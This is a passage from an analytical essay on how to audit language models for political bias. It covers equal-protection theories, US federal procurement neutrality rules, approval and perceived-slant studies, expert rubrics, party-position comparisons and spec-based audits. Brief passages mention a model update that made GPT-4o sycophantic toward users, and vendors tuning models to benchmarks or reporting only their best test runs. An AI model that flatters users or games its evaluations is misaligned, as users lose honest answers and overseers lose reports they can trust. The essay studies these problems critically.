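The first and third rules in the table are versions of anticlassification and antisubordination. *The Strange Career of Antisubordination* (Driver, 2024) describes these as the two competing readings of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Segregated schools violated both, because they sorted children by race and marked Black children as inferior. The two readings conflict over affirmative action. When the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's race-conscious admissions in 2023, it used the anticlassification slogan "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." The legal scholar Owen Fiss had set out the opposing view in 1976, that the Constitution prohibits laws and practices that worsen or perpetuate the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group. He did so partly to protect affirmative action from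 this kind of argument.

A swap test applies anticlassification because the auditor counts any difference in treatment against the model, regardless of which group has less power or whether the difference helps that group. Suppose a chatbot gives a white man and a Black woman the same advice about negotiating a salary, but adds a paragraph about pay discrimination to the woman's answer. The chatbot clearly fails under anticlassification, but under antisubordination the result depends on whether the paragraph helps her get a fair salary or discourages her from asking for more.

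People who care about subordination can disagree about such effects. Driver shows that opponents of affirmative action have often argued that it subordinates the people it is meant to help. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in 1974 that it put "a stamp of inferiority" on Black and brown students, and Justice Clarence Thomas later made similar arguments. Derrick Bell, a prominent scholar on the left, also wrote that it surrounds minority applicants with suspicions of incompetence. Driver also finds that some of the Supreme Court's most notorious opinions, including the 1896 opinion upholding segregated railway carriages, at least claimed to consider whether a law subordinated anyone. An auditor who adopts antisubordination still has to find out how the model's behaviour affects people, and those findings may be as contested as the norm.

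The best argument for antisubordination is that ignoring group membership preserves any advantages built into the remaining criteria. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a hiring system whose designers have to define a "good employee". It cites the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that such definitions reward people for sharing certain values and following unspoken social rules. A system that marks down every applicant with an unfamiliar manner will pass a swap test on ethnicity. It will still mostly penalize people who grew up outside the dominant culture, so treating it as neutral because it never mentions ethnicity would be like treating segregation as neutral because it restricted both races.

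Defenders of anticlassification can reply that formal equality is the only rule that political rivals can share. To apply antisubordination to politics, an auditor would have to decide which side is subordinate. Conservatives could point to universities and newsrooms, and progressives could point to wealth and the courts. Each could demand that chatbots favour its own side as a remedy. Under a rule against different treatment, the auditor doesn't have to settle this dispute, and each side is protected when the other is in power. Anyone can also check whether a model follows the rule by sending it the two prompts, without tracing its effects on society.

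This argument is strong for political parties, because they take turns in power, people can leave them, and neither party has a stable claim to be the disadvantaged one. It is weaker for race, because people can't leave the group and a disadvantage can last for generations. The word "only" in the argument is also too strong, since rivals could share other rules, such as letting a politically balanced panel approve the answers. And a rule that rivals share in general terms may not help them judge a particular pair, such as an insult to a minority and an insult to the majority.

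A swap test on party names is therefore closer to neutral than a swap test on race, which would count even the diabetes screening threshold as biased.

### The US government's neutrality rules

The US government has made neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for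 them or can readily see them.

The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma. It could have named one dogma from each side, or none. Because it names only a commitment of the administration's opponents, the neutrality rule would itself do badly in a test that uses mirrored pairs. The White House budget office left the example out when it restated the principle in a memorandum to agencies, M-26-04.

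That memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), tells agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems too. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

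At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Depending on how they plan to use the model, they may ask for more, including:

- system prompts, content filters and training steps that affect accuracy
- any training done abroad, and any changes made to comply with foreign or state regulations
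- the vendor's own bias evaluations and methods, for which OMB gives the example of "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics"
- changes that a reseller has made to another company's model

The memorandum gives consistency testing as one example of what an agency may ask about. OMB doesn't require a particular test or set a passing score, and it discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

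The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, includes a contract clause requiring that a system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Contractors must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and give the government summary results on request. They must recheck compliance every year and fix any material bias at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. The clause does not cover the department's management and operating contracts.

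Other agencies followed in the autumn. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, had spent months revising its own clause. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections, including to the clause's "unbiased AI principles". GSA then made some of the changes that industry groups had requested and issued the clause ahead of formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Later that week, the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on the same two principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

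*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) supports the aims of OMB's memorandum but objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves. An earlier OMB memorandum on buying AI required independent evaluation, and this one doesn't mention it. Vendors can tune their models to well-known benchmarks and satisfy the documentation requirement with vague answers. User complaints go to the vendor, which has an obvious conflict of interest. Hickok also calls the "where practicable" exception for existing contracts a massive loophole, because most leading developers already had contracts. For example, xAI had agreed in September 2025 to supply its Grok models for 18 months at 42 cents per agency.

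Hickok doubts that the administration enforces its principles even-handedly. Her organisation and others warned OMB that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned the Holocaust's death toll. By March 2026 the government was still expanding its use of Grok. If an administration enforced a rule against double standards only on left-leaning models, that would itself be a double standard, though one case isn't enough to establish a pattern.

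### Whether a consistency score would show compliance

A vendor could not show that its model is truth-seeking just by scoring 99 percent on a test like Anthropic's, because a model could deny established history to everyone who asked and still write equally good essays for both parties. Grok 4 was among the top scorers in 2025, but Hickok doesn't link her examples to a particular version of Grok, so they may not involve the model Anthropic tested.

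The score is also poor evidence about OMB's version of neutrality, which concerns what developers intend. A model that leans left because of its training text, without anyone having planned it, would fail a consistency test but wouldn't violate the ban on intentional partisanship. A developer could also deliberately train a model to adopt the views of a small centrist party and treat every request alike, and that model could pass the test despite violating the ban.

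The Department of Energy's clause is closer to what an audit can measure, because it covers systematic favouritism whether or not anyone intended it. A large net lean across many well-chosen pairs would be good evidence of a violation. A high even-handedness score is weaker evidence of compliance, because the clause covers default behaviour, when the user hasn't asked for a particular perspective, and many prompts in Anthropic's test do ask for one, for example by requesting a persuasive essay. The *Washington Post*'s questions are closer to what the clause covers, and GPT-5.5 looked much less balanced on those than on Anthropic's test.

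Read literally, the clause also conflicts with itself, because it requires accurate answers but forbids the system to disadvantage any viewpoint by default. A truthful answer about the cause of global warming disadvantages the view that humans aren't responsible. The clause doesn't specify which requirement takes priority. A contracting officer could apply the neutrality requirement only to questions the evidence hasn't settled, but would then have to decide which questions those are.

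Any score is harder to trust when a vendor tests its own model. Suppose a model treats 90 percent of pairs equally, and its vendor runs ten separate tests of 200 pairs each and reports only the best result. Chance alone would typically raise the reported score to about 93 percent. The choice of test matters far more than picking the best of ten results, since a model like GPT-5.5 can score well for even-handedness and badly for Sentiment Consistency, and neither measure has priority under OMB's memorandum.

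The Department of Energy limits this freedom by requiring test suites that the government has approved. This gives an administration with its own political interests a say in which prompts count as equivalent and the power to withhold payment. Supporters can apply Wechsler's test by asking whether they would accept the same clause if their opponents approved the prompts.

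## Standards that take the norm from people or published rules

To avoid relying on a vendor or an administration with a stake in the result, some researchers take the norm from ordinary people on both sides of an issue, experts, political parties, or rules the developer has published.

### Equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. Under this standard, a model asked about a controversial topic should give an answer that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their view, and that percentage should be as high as possible. Stray bases the standard on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which aims for articles that opponents can all accept as accurate about their own views, even though they still disagree.

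Suppose 80 percent of a policy's supporters and 30 percent of its opponents approve of answer A. Answer B gets 60 percent approval from each side, and answer C gets 20 percent from each. B and C are equally balanced, but B is better because more people approve of it. Unlike a consistency test, this method doesn't require a matching question from the other side.

Stray considers a simpler definition, under which a neutral model never changes anyone's political views. He rejects it because such a model would have to hide good arguments from anyone they might persuade. He counts both sides equally because the people on each side have equal dignity, and he doesn't assume that their views are equally good.

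In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 20 American issues that are mainly about values. For each issue they chose a survey question that splits people into two sides, such as whether abortion should be legal, and ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. Five models each gave a default answer to every Reddit question. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for one side, an answer arguing for the other, and a balanced answer that gave each side a paragraph of the same length. The 7,434 participants each read four answers without knowing which model wrote them and rated each on seven statements, for 208,152 ratings in all. The main statement was "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

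| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
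| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's default answers were as evenly liked as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less. The formal definition of maximum equal approval rules out such answers by picking the most equally approved answer on the Pareto frontier. An answer is on that frontier if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues, and Grok's default answer was on it for one.

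On average, each side's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10 percent below its approval of an answer that took its side. The gap was larger on some issues, including abortion (26 percent for conservatives) and moving police funding to social services (14 percent for liberals). One participant objected to the balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin".

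That participant's complaint shows that the survey's wording matters, because someone can think an answer represents their view fairly and still disapprove of it for including the other view. Stray's original definition asks about fair inclusion, while the study's main results use approval. The study also asked whether each answer was fair, and on average participants rated balanced answers at most 2 percent lower than answers that took their side. People evidently find an answer that argues only for their side about as fair as a balanced one, so the method can detect one-sidedness only because the other side rates the answer too.

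Getting equal approval from both sides can also require treating them unequally. If conservatives distrusted AI more than liberals did, an answer might have to favour the conservative side to get equal ratings. A group could also gain more space in models' answers by withholding its approval. Neither problem appeared in the averages here, since answers that gave each side equal space also got nearly equal approval.

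Critics often object that formal equality preserves the status quo when one side has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, and that minorities often have less power. They also argue that favouring the weaker side would drive the other side to different sources, which would make every other dispute harder to resolve, and that people disagree about which side is weaker.

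The first reply works only when the smaller side is also weaker, but on taxing the wealthy, the smaller side may include most of the wealthy. The second reply is a good practical reason for having some widely trusted models, but it gives a poor person no reason to think the answers are just. The third reply is the strongest and is also the best argument for using anticlassification between parties. Stray and colleagues accept that unequal weights may sometimes be better.

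They also expect equal approval to favour accurate answers, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side. They haven't tested this expectation, and it could be wrong where many people on one side reject a well-supported fact. For example, an answer that presented the cause of global warming as an open question might please more people on that side than an accurate one.

Someone also has to decide which views count as sides. Stray and colleagues suggest guaranteeing representation to any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of positions an answer covers. The rule doesn't determine k, which depends on how long the designers want answers to be. A view held by 15 percent of people would be guaranteed a place if k is 10, where the threshold is 10 percent, but not if k is 4, where it is 25 percent.

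### Perceived slant

A Stanford survey asked 10,007 Americans which side an AI model's answer favoured. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, had the second-largest perceived left lean.

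Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Their agreement is good evidence that the answers favoured one side's arguments. Such ratings could reflect the raters' politics more than the answers, since psychologists have repeatedly found a hostile media effect, in which partisans see even-handed coverage as biased against them. This effect could explain the Republicans' ratings, but it should make Democrats see a lean to the right.

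Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal favours nobody, so an answer can avoid slant and still be useless. An answer can also sound neutral without being accurate. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers and rated them as better. The answers also used more words like "balance", "careful" and "complex", which a model could learn to use even when the evidence has settled the question.

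Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, told Harrison that some facts or principles may need to outweigh perceptions of slant. He also worries that neutral answers could reinforce the status quo. He advises companies to decide which values they won't compromise on, a choice they can't settle by surveying people about perceived slant.

### Editorial rules written by experts

Hall also worked on a standard based on professional judgement. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI news answers built by Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals wrote the rules, and other specialists applied them to sample answers. The researchers then adjusted model judges until they reproduced the specialists' verdicts.

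The experts concluded that nobody can tell whether an answer is neutral without looking at the question. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, a companion paper, explains how the rules vary:

| Type of prompt | What a neutral answer does |
|---|---|
| Directed: asks for one side's case | Makes that case; refusing is a failure of neutrality |
| Loaded: contains a false premise or a pejorative description | Corrects the premise without overcorrecting |
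| Normative: asks what should happen | Presents the positions in a balanced way, without steering |
| Open-ended | Calls the issue nuanced only if the content really is complex |

Purely factual questions have a separate standard, and under the rules, treating strong and weak evidence as equivalent is also a failure. The experts can therefore approve some differences that a consistency test might penalise. Suppose one user asks why rent control increases the supply of housing and another asks why it reduces it. Most studies contradict the first premise, so the model should challenge it and answer the second question directly. A judge that only compared the model's willingness to go along with each request, perhaps in a mirrored pair like those in Anthropic's Paired Prompts, would mark the model down.

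Independent experts applied the neutrality rules fairly consistently, with an agreement score of 0.72 after allowing for chance. They agreed much less about whether individual factual claims were true (0.39), mostly because they differed over how strictly to read phrases such as "most states". The high agreement on neutrality shows that the rules are clear, but it doesn't show that they are good, because experts can also apply a bad rule consistently.

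Wilde and colleagues used the rules to test four models on 3,135 prompts:

| Model | Neutral answers | Answers with no false claims | Direction of slanted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 4.9 left for each right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 12.7 left for each right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 15.5 left for each right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 4.2 right for each left |

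The ratios in the last column exaggerate some differences because they don't reflect how many answers were slanted. Claude's ratio is more than twice Gemini's. But if every failure leaned left or right, about 16 percent of Claude's answers would lean left and 1 percent right, compared with 14 and 3 percent of Gemini's. The net lean is therefore at most about 15 points to the left for Claude, 11 to the left for Gemini, 22 to the left for GPT-5.5 and 18 to the right for Grok.

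Results in the factual column also depend on answer length, since an answer with more claims has more chances to contain a false one. Claude's answers averaged 17 checkable claims and Gemini's averaged 11. Even so, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the four models and had the largest possible net lean, so an auditor who measured only accuracy or only neutrality would misjudge it.

Some of the experts' rules are politically contestable. When scoring sources, NewsBench treats Al Jazeera as state-controlled, like Russia's RT, but treats the BBC and the American broadcaster NPR as editorially independent. Someone who distrusts public broadcasters would classify the BBC and NPR differently. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might set different targets. Outsiders can't check every rule, because Forum AI keeps the full decision procedure private.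 It also withholds the test prompts, which is easier to justify because vendors could train on them.

### Party positions

Swedish newspapers publish the positions of the country's eight parliamentary parties in online quizzes that match voters with parties. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) used these positions to study six models before the September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as a blog post or a speech, and three framings (neutral, for and against), and collected 148,302 responses.

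Another model classified each text, and the researchers scored it from −2 (argues only against the proposal) to +2 (argues only for it). They compared each model's average score on neutrally framed prompts with each party's position on 97 of the proposals. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's press release about the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), concludes that the models usually end up in the middle of Swedish politics.

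The distances only weakly support that conclusion. The quizzes place parties at −2, −1, +1 or +2, never at 0, the neutral score. A model that wrote a neutral text on every proposal would therefore be 1 point from a party that agreed or disagreed and 2 points from one that completely agreed or disagreed. Its closest party would be the one that chose the strongest options least often, whatever that party stood for. OpenAI's model comes nearest to this case, because on 77 of the 107 proposals most of its texts were neutral.

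The wording of the prompts may also have influenced the models. In the paper's example, a "neutral" prompt asks for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already suggests a side. No model mostly opposed any neutrally framed proposal. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals are politically opposed. A model that tends to argue for whatever the prompt proposes can look centrist because its left-wing and right-wing essays cancel out.

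Grok's scores don't fit that explanation. It opposed the third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly supported the repeal (+1.92), taking the conservative side both times. Comparing proposals that point in opposite political directions reveals a lean that the average distance to a party can hide. The researchers had not finished checking the classifier against human coders, so the exact scores may change.

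Even with perfect measurements, an auditor would have to explain why a model should be close to a party, or equally far from all of them. Parties also change their positions, and a standard based on those positions would change with them, as the midpoint between two partisan texts does. Bruinsma and colleagues note that models leaned towards the Democrats in a similar American study, and suggest that the difference may arise because Swedish politics is further left, in which case the same answer could be centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States.

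### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives randomly selected people evidence and time to discuss it, then asks what they think. Surveys, by contrast, record people's first reactions, and parties have to win elections. Phan and colleagues suggested training models towards the preferences of a citizens' assembly. Assemblies are slow and expensive, so it is tempting to simulate them with language models.

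Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives reasons not to treat simulated discussions as substitutes for human assemblies. The evidence is 1,980 simulated discussions, each with five AI participants, on 12 topics from real assemblies. These discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the AI participants began with only about a third of the variety of views of human assemblies. Their views also moved further apart during discussion, while human participants' views usually move closer together.

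Flechtner measures the quality of a group's reasoning with the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "costs matter more than speed", and rank some policies. For each pair of participants, let c be the correlation between their ratings and p the correlation between their rankings. Then

index = 1 − 2 × (average of |c − p| over all pairs)

Two people whose agreement is c = 0.6 on considerations and p = 0.5 on policies score 0.8, because the two levels of agreement are close. If p were −0.2, they would score −0.6. People who disagree strongly can still score well if they disagree about policies about as much as they disagree about considerations. The models' scores rose only slightly after discussion, and mostly on practical rather than ethical questions.

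The index measures consistency, so it has the same limitation as a consistency audit. Five identical participants would have c = p = 1 in every pair and get a perfect score, however bad their shared opinion. Flechtner therefore measures the variety of views separately.

Stray and colleagues suggest using simulated respondents to rate new answers, which would avoid recruiting thousands of people each time. They would validate the simulations against their human ratings. That check should cover each side of each issue separately, because the simulated respondents' lack of variety could make both sides appear to approve of an answer that one real side would reject. In May 2025 Hall thought AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately enough for this purpose.

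### A developer's own rules

Auditors can also hold developers to their own promises, since several companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree with users, contrary to OpenAI's published specification. A critic could call this a failure without deciding how much a chatbot should flatter people.

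*SpecEval* (2025) turned this kind of criticism into a systematic audit. One model writes prompts to test each statement in a developer's rules, the developer's model answers them, and a judge decides whether each answer complies. The main results use the developer's own model as the judge, to measure what the researchers call three-way consistency between the rules, the answers and the judge. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84 percent on Anthropic's rules. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a developer can't easily blame an unsympathetic auditor for violations found by its own judge, while a high score may result from the model and judge misreading a rule in the same way.

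To apply this to political bias, suppose a developer publishes the following rule: "The assistant may decline to write satire about politicians, but a politician's party must not affect whether it declines." Both this rule and the results below are invented.

1. **Rule.** The auditor reads the rule and notes that party is irrelevant to whether the model declines. The developer has therefore already made part of the equivalence judgement.
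2. **Pair.** The auditor asks for a satirical poem about a fictional senator who missed half of this year's votes. The second prompt is identical except that the senator belongs to the other party. Inventing the senator avoids arguments about whether two real politicians have equally bad records.
3. **Responses.** The auditor sends each prompt 20 times. The model writes 18 poems about the Republican and 9 about the Democrat.
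4. **Verdict.** If party made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 0.6 percent of the time. The auditor concludes that the model broke the rule on this request, and repeats the test with other names and topics before calling it a general pattern.

As with the model that joked only about Republicans, the auditor can detect the violation only by comparing responses. The rule covers only refusals, so a model that wrote every poem but made the ones about Republicans crueller would still comply.

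A broader rule, such as "treat comparable requests equally", would cover cruelty, but the auditor would again have to judge which requests are comparable and what counts as equal treatment. The developer's commitment is more useful when it names the features that must not matter and the behaviour they must not affect. Rulebooks can also contain conflicting rules, in which case a model may be able to follow one rule only by breaking another. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) examines such conflicts.

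The developer also controls the rules. If its model failed the satire test, the developer could add an exception for senators, and the same responses would pass. Auditors should therefore test a model against the rules in force when it was released, and report later changes with the result.

If the published rule were "The assistant declines to write satire about Democrats," a model that wrote all 20 poems about the Republican and none about the Democrat would follow it. The audit would find no violation, although the model would plainly be biased. A less obvious case is a rule against satire of whichever party is in government. It names no party, and each party would benefit in turn, but it would protect the people with the most power from ridicule.

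Publishing such rules at least lets users see them and choose another product. Someone who wants the developer to change the rules has to argue that parties deserve equal treatment, or that citizens should be free to mock their government. The developer can't answer that argument by showing that its model follows the rules.
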